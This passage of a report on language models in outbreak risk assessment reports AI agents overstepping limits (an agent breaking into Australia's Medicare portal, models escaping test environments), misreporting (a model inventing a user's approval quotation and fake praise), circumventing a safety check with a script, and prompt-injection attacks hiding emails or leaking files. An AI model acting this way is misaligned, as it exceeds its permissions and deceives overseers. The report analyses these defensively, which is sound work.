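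A model can be perfectly calibrated but still useless for choosing which signals to check, as it would be if it gave every signal in the invented example a probability of 0.5%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose three of ten outbreaks spread. Forecasting 30% for all ten gives a score of 0.21. Forecasting 80% for the three that spread and 10% for the others gives 0.019, even though those forecasts are too cautious and therefore less well calibrated.

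Even 25 forecasts are too few to check calibration. If a well-calibrated system makes 25 forecasts at 80%, between 16 and 24 of them will almost always come true. But a system whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time would also get between 16 and 24 right in about two out of five sets of 25.

The tests that showed GPT-4 becoming less well calibrated after reinforcement learning used questions with known answers. In an outbreak, the answer often doesn't exist yet and much of the evidence is missing, so a model could be well calibrated on the test questions and still be badly overconfident about an epidemic. An authority that wants to use a model's probabilities should log each one from the first day, with a date by which it can be checked.

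### When few reports mean little testing

The encephalitis draft mistakenly treated missing evidence as a sign of low risk. Suppose one district tests 200 patients and 12 (6%) are positive, while another tests two patients and both are negative. If the infection were equally common in both districts, both tests in the second district would still be negative 88% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 6% with the usual 95% confidence would take 49 tests, all negative.

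Language models may make this problem worse because they work from text. A district with few clinics, few journalists and poor internet access produces little text, even if many people are ill. This was the case in Ituri during the first two months of the Ebola outbreak.

The error can also reinforce itself. If an authority sends testing teams to the districts the model rates as highest risk, they find more cases there. The next assessment then has more evidence of risk in those districts, while untested districts continue to look safe.

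A simple improvement is to give the model the number of tests, the share of clinics that reported and the date of the last report alongside each case count. Code can then print "no tests" where a table would otherwise show zero cases. For districts without data, it makes more sense to pick the few where an undetected outbreak would do the most harm and send someone to take samples than to raise the risk level of them all. Most of these districts have no outbreak, so raising every level would give staff many more false alarms.

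### The Andes hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius

In May 2026, several authorities had to rate the risk from a small outbreak on a cruise ship while much of the evidence was missing. They published their reasoning and the outcome is known, so the case is a good example of what an automated assessment would have to get right.

The MV Hondius left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April. A passenger fell ill on 6 April and died on board five days later, and nobody tested him for a virus. The United Kingdom told WHO about a cluster of severe respiratory illness on 2 May, and a laboratory confirmed a hantavirus in another passenger the same day. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but the Andes virus, found in South America, is the only one known to spread from person to person.

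On 4 May, when there were seven cases, two of them confirmed, WHO rated the global risk as low in *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026). A day later, ECDC rated the risk to Europe as very low in *Hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship under investigation* (2026). ECDC acknowledged that nobody had yet identified the type of hantavirus or established whether passengers were infecting each other. Its reasons for the rating were that the ship was taking control measures and that hantaviruses don't spread easily between people.

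The second reason is sound. Even the Andes virus, the worst candidate, had only caused limited clusters, so the rating didn't depend on knowing which virus it was. The control measures are a weaker reason because some passengers had already left. One had flown to Johannesburg on 25 April while ill, and another had gone home to Switzerland and developed symptoms there on 1 May, as WHO later reported. Measures on the ship couldn't stop either of them from infecting others. A program that only checked ECDC's facts would have missed this weakness.

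By 6 May, laboratories had identified the Andes virus. In *Hantavirus-associated cluster of illness on a cruise ship* (2026), ECDC kept its rating and wrote that a widespread outbreak was unlikely if authorities applied control measures. That condition matters because in the largest known outbreak of the virus, in Argentina in 2018–2019, each patient infected about two others on average before controls began. A summary that shortens "low if we act" to "low" could lead an official to conclude that no action is needed.

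ECDC also treated everyone on the ship as a close contact, although it said it still lacked epidemiological evidence of spread between people on board. It deliberately went beyond the published facts because monitoring too many passengers seemed a smaller mistake than monitoring too few. In *Cruise ship hantavirus outbreak*, ECDC's director, Pamela Rendi-Wagner, cited "many uncertainties" and called for a precautionary approach.

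The ratings then barely changed as the evidence grew.

| Date of assessment | Cases reported | Risk to the public | Risk to people who had been on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 7 | Europe: very low | No level given |
| 8 May | 8 | World: low | Moderate |
| 13 May | 11 | World: low | Moderate |
| 28 May | 13 | World: low | Moderate |
| 29 May | 13 | United States: low | High (US residents only) |

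"Very low" for Europe and "low" for the world may mean much the same, because WHO's scale has nothing below "low". WHO kept both of its levels when it reassessed the event in mid-May, in *Rapid #risk #assessment, acute event of potential public health concern* (2026). By late May, WHO estimated that each case was leading to 0.7 new cases on average, so the outbreak was shrinking. Four broad levels can't show this kind of change. Testers would need the probabilities behind a model's levels to find out whether it updates sensibly.

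Some public wording was stronger than the evidence. *Hantavirus outbreak risk to public 'absolutely low'* (AFP, 2026) quoted WHO spokesman Christian Lindmeier as calling the risk to the public "absolutely low" on 8 May, and reported that the virus spreads only through "very close contact". WHO's notice of the same day gave the global risk as low, without the "absolutely". On 28 May, WHO wrote that the routes of transmission were still uncertain and might include airborne spread, and that some highly infectious people might infect others through less contact. A model that retrieved the news story and the notices should prefer the notices, even though the quotation is shorter and easier to repeat.

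### Different levels from the same facts

Canada's rating depended on which part of the risk counted most. In a rapid risk assessment completed on 8 May, the Public Health Agency of Canada rated the likelihood that an infected traveller would arrive within two weeks as moderate. It rated the impact as major for infected people but minor for the population. The agency based the overall level on the impact on the population, so it rated the overall risk to the population as low. Combining the likelihood of arrival with the severity for patients would probably have given a higher level from the same facts. The agency explained its choice, so readers can disagree with it. A passenger later fell ill in Canada, but the virus did not spread further.

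In *Risk to the United States from the 2026 Andes Virus Outbreak* (2026), the US CDC rated the risk to US residents who had been on the ship as high, based on a moderate likelihood of infection and a high impact. The day before, WHO had rated the risk to everyone who had been on board as moderate. Both agencies counted 13 cases and three deaths. The groups are not identical and CDC uses its own scales, so both ratings could be right. But a test that used WHO's rating as the correct answer would mark CDC's as wrong.

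One quiet month also can't show that "high" was too high. WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July, with the total still at 13 cases (*Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations*, 2026). That is 7% of the 187 people who were on the ship at some point. If each of the 26 US residents had independently had a 7% chance of falling ill, there would still have been a 15% chance that none of them did.

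CDC had "high confidence" in its rating, although it listed several uncertainties, including how much exposure each traveller had. For CDC, confidence reflects the quality, extent and agreement of the evidence, not the probability that the rating is right. A model trained on many such documents may write "high confidence" in either sense or neither, so an authority should ask it separately for a grade for the evidence and a probability for a specific event.

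A summary could make a similar mistake with what the agencies wrote about people without symptoms. CDC stated that in past outbreaks only people with symptoms had infected others. ECDC reasoned that patients are probably somewhat infectious a day or two before symptoms start, because infectiousness peaks on the first day of symptoms. These statements are compatible, but a summary should make clear that CDC described recorded cases and ECDC made an inference.

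CDC also listed in advance what could change its assessment, such as a case in someone who had never been on the ship or evidence of spread before symptoms. This is easy to copy in an automated system by requiring the model to output a similar list whenever it proposes a level. Ordinary code can then check for some of the listed changes and request a new assessment if one occurs.

The judgement that the public risk was low held up well, since all the confirmed cases were among people who had travelled on the ship. But it is hard to know how much of this was due to the virus and how much to the response. Authorities identified more than 600 contacts in 32 countries, territories and areas, and health workers followed people who could have become ill. This monitoring made the lack of further cases informative, unlike the lack of reports from a district without a laboratory. By 17 June, ECDC's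 *Andes hantavirus outbreak in cruise ship* (2026) rated the likelihood of additional cases as very low.

Evidence alone can't set some thresholds, such as the length of quarantine. WHO estimated a 96% probability of safe release after 42 days and 91% after 35, and recommended 42 days for the high-risk contacts, who numbered about 320. Suppose 5% of them were infected, which is roughly the rate CDC gives for households in earlier outbreaks. If the percentages are the chance that an infected contact would have fallen ill by then, the extra week would prevent the early release of 0.8 infected people on average. It would add 320 person-weeks of quarantine, or 400 for each early release prevented. WHO justified its precautionary approach partly by the severity of the disease and the relatively low burden of additional control measures. Someone who gave more weight to lost weeks of work could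 accept all these figures and still choose 35 days.

### Shared errors and circular reporting

WHO, ECDC, CDC and Canada all rated the risk to the public as low or very low, but their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had worked independently. WHO, ECDC and Canada all cite the same study of the Argentine outbreak, by Martínez and colleagues (2020), so if it underestimated how easily the virus spreads, all three could have made the same mistake. A WHO reviewer also commented on ECDC's brief, and the Public Health Agency of Canada based its method on WHO's tool. Some overlap is unavoidable with such a rare virus.

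In the false-alarm example, an alert from the system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a 9% chance of being real. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy flags the same signal, the chance rises to 64%. The chance stays at 9% if the second system is the same model reading the same article. An official who mistakes that second alert for independent confirmation would overestimate the probability about sevenfold.

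The same problem applies to missed threats. If two neighbouring countries use independent systems that each miss 5% of threats, both would miss only one threat in 400. If they use the same model on the same reports, both could miss one in 20. Neighbours are normally a useful backup, because one country may notice an outbreak that has spread from the other. One advantage of a shared model is that every country using it can benefit when someone corrects an error.

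Circular reporting happens when copies of one report appear to confirm each other. For example, a blog reposted WHO's mid-May assessment of the hantavirus outbreak, so software that counts web pages would count one judgement as two sources. Automated summaries make circular reporting much easier. One agent summarises a rumour, an office posts the summary, and another agent finds the post and cites it as support for the rumour. The answer to WHO's triage question about whether several independent sources carry a report is then wrongly "yes".

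Corrections can also get lost. WHO's count of 11 cases on 13 May included a passenger in the United States with one positive and one negative test. Further tests were negative, and WHO removed the case two days later. Anyone relying on a 13 May summary would still have the old total, and a summary of that summary might omit that the case was inconclusive.

The best defence is to trace every report to its origin and count the origins, leaving out automated summaries. For a second opinion on a risk level, an authority should give the original documents, without the first answer, to a different model or, preferably, an experienced assessor.

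## Manipulated sources, confidential data and unauthorised actions

Tracing each report to its origin protects an assessment against careless copying, but someone may also plant a false report. The harm depends on what the system can do after reading it.

A model that only summarises documents its user pastes in can at worst return a misleading summary. If it also searches the open web, strangers can write part of its input. A login to the laboratory database gives it access to records those strangers can't see. If it can send email or post on a website, it can pass on those records or issue a warning. Each of these abilities is useful in an emergency operations centre, and most of the danger comes from combining them.

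### Instructions hidden in sources

Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that a model takes as an instruction. It happens because a model receives its instructions and its sources as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts come from its user. In the encephalitis example, a web page might contain an instruction for any agent reading it to leave the hospital out of its summary, which an agent might follow even though a person would find it odd.

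*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models by indirect prompt injection. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. In one scenario, an agent looking for urgent emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. An agent in an EOC could omit a laboratory result in the same way.

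These rates are an upper bound for a single exchange, because the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the risk grows with repeated exposure. If an agent came across ten planted instructions a week and each had a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work within a year would be 93%, or 41% if each had a 0.1% chance.

Newer models vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against the most resistant of the other companies' models. For most of the other companies' models, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

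Anthropic also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, because real attackers adapt. In its other tests of Fable 5.1, the results depended heavily on the attacker.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that worked, without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an earlier model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
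| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Even with the safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. It had trained on those same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, advantages that someone attacking a health authority probably wouldn't have.

All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter detects dangerous cybersecurity content. A similar filter passes some biology questions to another older model, Claude Opus 5, so an outbreak agent could be running on a different model from the one the health authority chose. The authority should therefore test the whole product on outbreak material instead of relying on a score for the named model.

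It is unclear whether better training will ever completely solve prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it might not. The article also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but it is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

### Planted rumours

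A filter for prompt injection won't catch a false rumour, because the rumour contains no instruction. The agent can work as intended and still raise an alert about an outbreak that someone invented, perhaps to close a competitor's market or embarrass a government. Dziemian and colleagues tested only planted instructions, so their rates don't apply to false rumours, and there seems to be no comparable public test with planted outbreak reports.

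WHO's triage questions help less against a deliberate lie than against a vague rumour, because an invented story can include a time, a place and a list of symptoms, and several accounts can repeat it. Tracing the accounts to their origin still helps, but the best check is to call the hospital named in the story.

Planted reports can also suppress an alert. A hundred false reports about one province could cause alert fatigue, so that staff dismiss any report from there. Reassuring posts could lead an agent that counts sources to dismiss a real outbreak. An authority can make such suppression harder by requiring someone to contact a hospital or laboratory before closing a credible signal, however many denials the agent has found.

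### Patient records and unpublished reports

An agent that assesses outbreaks may need patient records and unpublished outbreak reports, both of which are confidential. Leaked patient records can reveal a person's illness to neighbours or an employer. A leaked outbreak report can lead to travel or trade restrictions before anyone has verified it, and the country that supplied it may share less next time.

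VentureBeat describes a test by the security firm PromptArmor in which a user had connected Anthropic's Cowork to a folder of confidential files, and an instruction hidden in one file led the agent to send private data out. The attack worked on two Claude models, including Opus 4.5, which had the lowest failure rate in the competition. Two successes are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but they show that a good score in one set of scenarios doesn't rule out a serious leak in another.

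Leaks can also happen without an attacker. An agent might put a patient's details into a web search, or copy them from an internal report into a public draft. Removing names is often not enough. In the encephalitis cluster, one patient whose case was unconfirmed died, and in a small town a published sentence about that death could identify the person. If the model runs on a company's servers, the records also leave the authority's network. Running a model locally avoids this, but the authority has to maintain it and may have to accept a weaker model.

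### The Medicare breach and other unauthorised actions

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is the clearest recent case of an agent exceeding its task in a health setting, although the agent was not a health authority's own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament.

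The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

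Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That seems a fair description of the damage. But the agent was working on an ordinary research question, of the kind an emergency planner might ask, and Information Age mentions no planted instruction.

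The breach also went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past runs, but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. OpenAI has since apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

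Other cases come from cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, as it reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. According to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight letter to OpenAI*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported two unsanctioned actions that involved real outside accounts and were not necessary for the task. Agents in such tests are supposed to look for ways into computer systems, so these cases are weak evidence of how often an agent drafting situation reports would do the same.

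OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time to solve it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outbreak work includes many impossible tasks, such as counting encephalitis cases in a district with no laboratory. An agent's instructions should therefore allow "not available" as a complete answer and set a time limit.

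Anthropic monitored its everyday internal use of Fable 5.1 and found that fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses involved the model getting around a restriction in one of the ways Anthropic describes. At that rate, an agent producing 1,000 responses a day would do this at most about three times a month, not counting cases the monitoring missed.

Some of these cases would be serious in an EOC. In one, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. In a rarer case, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no person had answered, and it invented a message of praise from a user and reset the count. An agent waiting for an incident manager to approve a draft alert could similarly report an approval that nobody gave and send the draft.

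### Teams of agents

Several of the experimental systems, such as ARIES, divide an assessment among agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent using the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

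No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients. The test therefore shows which goal the agents give up.

The table shows how much worse teams of one manager and eight coders did on safety than single agents. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and, in the other, the share of recommended news articles that were not misinformation.

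| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points worse | 3 points worse |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 35–36 points worse | 12–17 points worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 | 1–5 points worse | 12–17 points worse |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An authority therefore can't use a test of a single agent, or of the team on a different task, to predict how the team will behave.

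Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each program had performed. This may have influenced its labels, even though it had to quote evidence.

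Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

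All the models were Claude models and neither task was an outbreak assessment, but the problem seems similar to one in Yang and colleagues' invented outbreak, where each agent completes its own step and none checks whether the virus in the wastewater is really influenza. A safety lead could check this. However, giving one agent power over everything also increases the damage it can do if manipulated, so in an EOC it would be safer to let the lead stop a draft but not send one.

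### Protections and their costs

These results suggest limiting what an agent can do when it fails, since no model resists every attack. Read-only access to the case database stops an agent from changing or deleting records. Staff then have to enter its corrections themselves, which takes time during a response. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks, and it works only if the software is secure. The Medicare portal was meant to supply statistics, but a flaw let the agent create a file. PM&C recommends limiting how many systems are connected to the internet and moving data into secure, centralised environments.

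Another protection is to separate public from confidential data. One agent reads the open web and has no access to patient records, while another reads the records and has no access to the internet. This separation also prevents either agent from connecting a rumour with an unusual laboratory result, which is one of the most valuable things such a system could do. A person can make the connection instead, or software can pass on a few fixed fields, such as the place, date and number of cases. Passing on whole articles would also pass on any instructions hidden in them, but fixed fields can leave out important details, such as reports of dead poultry.

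Only a person should be able to publish, using an account the agent can't access. The agent's report that someone has given approval isn't enough, as the invented quotation shows. The same rule has to cover email, since a draft sent to 50 clinics is effectively public. This will delay publication, particularly at night, so the authority needs someone on call.

Activity logs show which records an agent opened and what it sent. Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are often too long for people to inspect, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs. Ordinary code can flag the few events that matter most, such as a message to a new address or an attempt to change a record. The logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them, and protected because they may contain patient data.

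A further check compares the agent's text with a saved record before anyone sees it. *SafeSurveil-AIxBio* (Reddy, Eswar and Reddy, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype for antibiotic resistance that checks identities, numbers, citations and policy compliance, then allows the text, blocks it or refers it for review. The final demonstration used one case, so it shows that the software runs but not how many errors it would catch.

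### Working without the system

An EOC also has to keep working when the model or network is unavailable. In 2026, a fault stopped file uploads to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for about four hours, according to OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026). That is half the time between updates for a team that reports every eight hours. Interruptions can also last longer and have political causes. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. A flood or an attack can also cut off the EOC's own network.

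Security can require interruptions too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to tolerate brief outages of internet-facing services so that they can fix flaws quickly. This advice is sensible only if staff can keep working during the outage. A 2024 audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, found that Services Australia was not well placed to ensure business continuity after a significant cyber incident.

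A manual procedure needs a printed contact list, blank assessment forms, a recent dated copy of the case table, and a short list of sources to scan by hand. Staff also need to know when the system has stopped, because they could mistake an empty list of signals for a quiet day. Reddy and colleagues' prototype labels each panel as live, cached, fallback or unavailable, which is a simple way to prevent this mistake. If only a safety check fails, the agent should stop until the check is working again. When a safety check went down at Anthropic, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages.

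The main drawback is that staff get less practice. To prevent the loss of skills that Yang and colleagues warn about, an authority could have staff write one situation report a month without the system. Comparing that report with the system's draft would also show how well the tool performs against staff working without AI.

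## The authority of an automated advisory

When staff write a situation report, readers know whose judgement it contains. A report drafted by a model can look the same and carry as much authority, even if nobody has assessed the evidence. This matters most for an automated advisory, which is a warning or recommendation whose text or conclusion comes mainly from a machine.

### Legal power, expertise and influence

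The authority of a warning can mean three things. The first is the legal power to issue it, which comes from a law or an appointment. In the encephalitis example, the provincial health director may be the only person who can sign a public warning. The second is the expertise that makes the warning worth believing, such as that of an epidemiologist who has interviewed the patients' families. The third is the warning's influence on what people do. Clinics may test more patients, parents may keep children indoors at dusk, and traders may stop buying the province's pigs.

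Expertise and the legal power to act often belong to different people. A minister can close schools without knowing any epidemiology, even when a retired virologist with no such power knows more than the whole ministry. WHO's Director-General has the legal power to determine that an outbreak is an international emergency, but the recommendations that follow don't bind governments.

A language model has no legal power, and its expertise is uneven. It may have extensive information about encephalitis in general, but only what someone has written down about a particular cluster. Its draft can still have a lot of influence.

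An automated advisory may get some of its influence from its format. WHO's AIM toolkit fills in templates, so a hasty draft can have the same headings as a careful assessment. Once an authority publishes the text under its letterhead, most readers will assume that someone checked it. Reporters discovered that the "Make America Healthy Again" report cited nonexistent studies by looking up its citations.

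An official name may add less authority to a health message than expected. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 50 advertisements about the dangers of vaping. People who saw the label "Made by the World Health Organization" found the advertisements no more convincing than people who saw no label. But most young people already have a view on vaping, and an official name may matter more for an unfamiliar disease.

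Fluent prose can persuade people whether they think an AI or a human expert wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that AI had written it and others that a human expert had. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points, and the label made no measurable difference, although most participants believed it.

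Layout may matter too. For *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten American public-health professionals and ten members of the public about vaccines, opioid addiction and intimate partner violence. They sorted the participants' concerns into 11 risks in four areas: individuals, human-centred care, the information people rely on, and accountability. One concern was that a confident tone and a neat list make an answer look complete and ordered by importance. These concerns are about chatbots for the public and are not measured harms, but EpiPlanAgent's task lists and the ranked interventions in Yang and colleagues' invented outbreak have the same layout.

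A precise score has a similar effect. A reader told that "Ebola may well spread to Uganda" may ask how anyone knows. PDX's score of 80% looks like a measurement, and 83.4% would look even more exact, but a reader can't tell from either number whether the system is calibrated.

The simplest reason is lack of time. If the minister's briefing starts in ten minutes, a tool as fast as EpiPlanAgent can finish a plan before then but the staff probably can't, so the tool's draft is the only one available.

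### The argument that a model only advises

Supporters of these tools can reply that none of this matters much, because the model only advises. It has no power to issue a warning or close a market. An official reads its draft, accepts or rejects it, and signs, so the decision stays with the person who has the legal authority to make it.

WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (June 2026) takes roughly this position. It recommends treating AI findings as "provisional inputs", with people responsible for framing the question, judging the quality of the evidence and weighing the ethics. The paper draws on background research by the Governance Lab at New York University and on reviews by outside experts. It lists risks at each stage of policymaking but doesn't measure how common they are. Several of these risks give reason to doubt that advice leaves the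 decision unaffected.

The argument is right about the law, but it holds in practice only if officials can see the alternatives, can disagree without being punished, and aren't confined to the draft's framing of the discussion.

An official can only choose among options they know about. Suppose a model's draft advisory on an encephalitis outbreak recommends vaccination, mosquito spraying and public advice on repellents. The official may reorder the list or remove an item, but may not notice that it omits taking samples in the neighbouring district. WHO warns that AI recommendations may favour measures that worked in the past, overlook effects on other areas of policy, and leave out the experience of the people affected. An authority could require every draft to include the best rejected option and the option of waiting for more results. This would help, but the model would still choose which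 rejected option to include.

**Disagreeing without penalty.** Suppose the draft proposes "high" and the official thinks "moderate" is right.

| | The outbreak spreads | The outbreak doesn't spread |
|---|---|---|
| Official keeps "high" | The warning was correct | The official followed the system |
| Official changes it to "moderate" | The official overruled a written warning | Few people notice |

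If the draft proposes a high level and an official who is 90% sure that the outbreak won't spread lowers it, there is still a 10% chance that the official will have overruled a correct warning. Accepting the draft carries no such risk. Similarly, if the draft proposes "low" and the official raises it, the official is responsible for any false alarm. Accepting the draft is therefore safer for the official even when it is worse for the public, particularly if lawyers may later read the file. One remedy is to require a written reason for accepting a level as well as for changing it, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

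Officials need to know enough about an automated advisory to disagree with it. A public-health director in Zhou and colleagues' study doubted that she could ask the right questions about a language model or evaluate its effects. WHO says that relying too much on automated systems weakens an institution's ability to challenge them and may discourage officials from revising a policy when new evidence arrives.

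A draft can settle a question before anyone discusses it. If it opens by calling the encephalitis cases "a contained cluster", people at the meeting may debate whether the risk is low or moderate without asking whether the cluster is contained. WHO (2026) quotes its director for data and AI, Alain Labrique, as saying that the paper turns attention to how people define problems and design options, which happens well before anyone signs anything.

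Zhou and colleagues showed their groups a chatbot's answer about long-term opioid use for chronic pain, which stressed the benefits and played down the risks. One professional said its tone was perhaps the most positive she had ever seen in information on the subject. No member of the public raised a concern. The groups were tiny, but the difference is what one would expect, since people who already know the subject are more likely to notice a slanted framing than those who most need the information.

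### Human drafts do the same

An obvious objection is that human advisers already have this kind of influence. Ministers rarely write their own briefings. A civil servant who offers three options and puts the preferred one in the middle has also narrowed the choice, and a junior epidemiologist who contradicts the committee's paper may also face consequences. When the Public Health Agency of Canada based its overall hantavirus rating on the impact on the population rather than the impact on patients, a few people decided what the rating meant for everyone who read it.

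This reply is largely correct. Civil servants' drafts also influence decisions, so objecting to machine drafts on that ground would mean objecting to most of government. But a minister can ask a civil servant why the paper leaves out the neighbouring district, and the answer may be that the team phoned the hospital there and it had no cases. A model will also give a reason if asked, but it may compose that reason on the spot, and it can't have phoned the hospital. The civil servant is also identifiable and risks their reputation if the paper is wrong.

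Scale is another difference. Civil servants in different countries would probably frame a new outbreak in several ways, but they are less likely to if they all start from the same model's drafts.

Using a model to draft advisories also has advantages. A civil servant may slant a paper to please a minister or protect a department. A model has no departmental interests, and in a few minutes it can write one draft arguing for a "moderate" risk rating and another for "high". Few emergency teams would have time to write both by hand. Officials who receive both drafts can see more of the alternatives than they would in an ordinary committee paper.

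The claim that a model only advises is true in some offices but not in others. A health authority can partly check this by looking at how often officials change the risk level in the model's drafts. If officials who were really judging the drafts would change the level in at least one in 20, the chance that they would leave it unchanged in 100 drafts in a row is below 1%. An authority that finds such a run should suspect that the model is making the decisions, although the drafts may also have been very good.

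### Effects on travel, trade and public behaviour

An advisory also influences people outside the issuing authority's control. Governments abroad decide whether to stop flights, companies decide whether to cancel orders, and families decide whether to go to the clinic. In November 2021, many governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days of South Africa's report of the Omicron variant of COVID-19, although WHO advised against travel bans. These restrictions harmed South Africa even though its report was accurate. An inaccurate report could cause similar harm with no public-health benefit.

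Suppose an automated advisory on the encephalitis cluster names Japanese encephalitis as the probable cause because the cases are near rice fields and pig farms. Mosquitoes carry that virus from pigs to people, and nobody catches it by eating pork. Buyers may refuse the province's pork anyway, and tour operators may cancel trips. If the laboratory finds a different virus, the authority can correct the notice within an hour, but the farmers have already sold their pigs at a loss. Other provinces that see these losses may delay reporting their own clusters.

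The harm from a falsely reassuring advisory is harder to notice. Parents who read that the risk is low may wait another day before taking a feverish child to hospital. They are less likely to complain, because they can't easily know whether an earlier warning would have changed what they did.

Frequent false warnings can also cause alert fatigue in the public, as they do in analysts. An authority therefore needs much stronger evidence for a public notice than for an internal alert, even if the same software writes both.

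### Who answers for a wrong advisory

The simplest view is that whoever has the legal power to issue a warning is responsible for it. The Peoples Tribune's *Government must be crystal clear about the use of genAI* reports that Van Marum, a Dutch official, takes this view, holding the government responsible for everything it tells citizens and businesses because generative AI is a tool and can't bear responsibility.

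This rule is useful because the public knows whom to complain to. A pig farmer shouldn't have to find out which company trained the model. But the rule doesn't establish who made the mistake or who should ultimately pay for it. WHO notes that the liability of developers, policymakers and the people who put a system into use is unclear, which makes it hard to address grievances when someone is harmed. As an example of serious harm, it cites the Dutch government's use of an algorithm in assessing childcare benefits, which led to racial profiling and false accusations against thousands of families.

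Suppose the encephalitis advisory gives 40 confirmed cases instead of 12. If the developer knew that its product often confuses suspected and confirmed cases but didn't disclose this, the developer bears most of the blame. If the developer published the error rate and the health authority didn't read it before buying the product, the authority is at fault. If the model correctly copied a hospital table that had the wrong heading, the hospital has to explain the error. And if the duty officer had the correct table and an hour to compare it with the draft, the officer should have caught the error.

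In practice the officer may be blamed whatever happened, because the officer signed the advisory. A social worker in Zhou and colleagues' focus groups feared that practitioners would bear the legal and professional risk when a model gave poor information. A duty officer with five minutes to check a draft containing 30 figures has ten seconds for each. Holding that officer responsible protects the managers who set the workload and does not prevent the next error.

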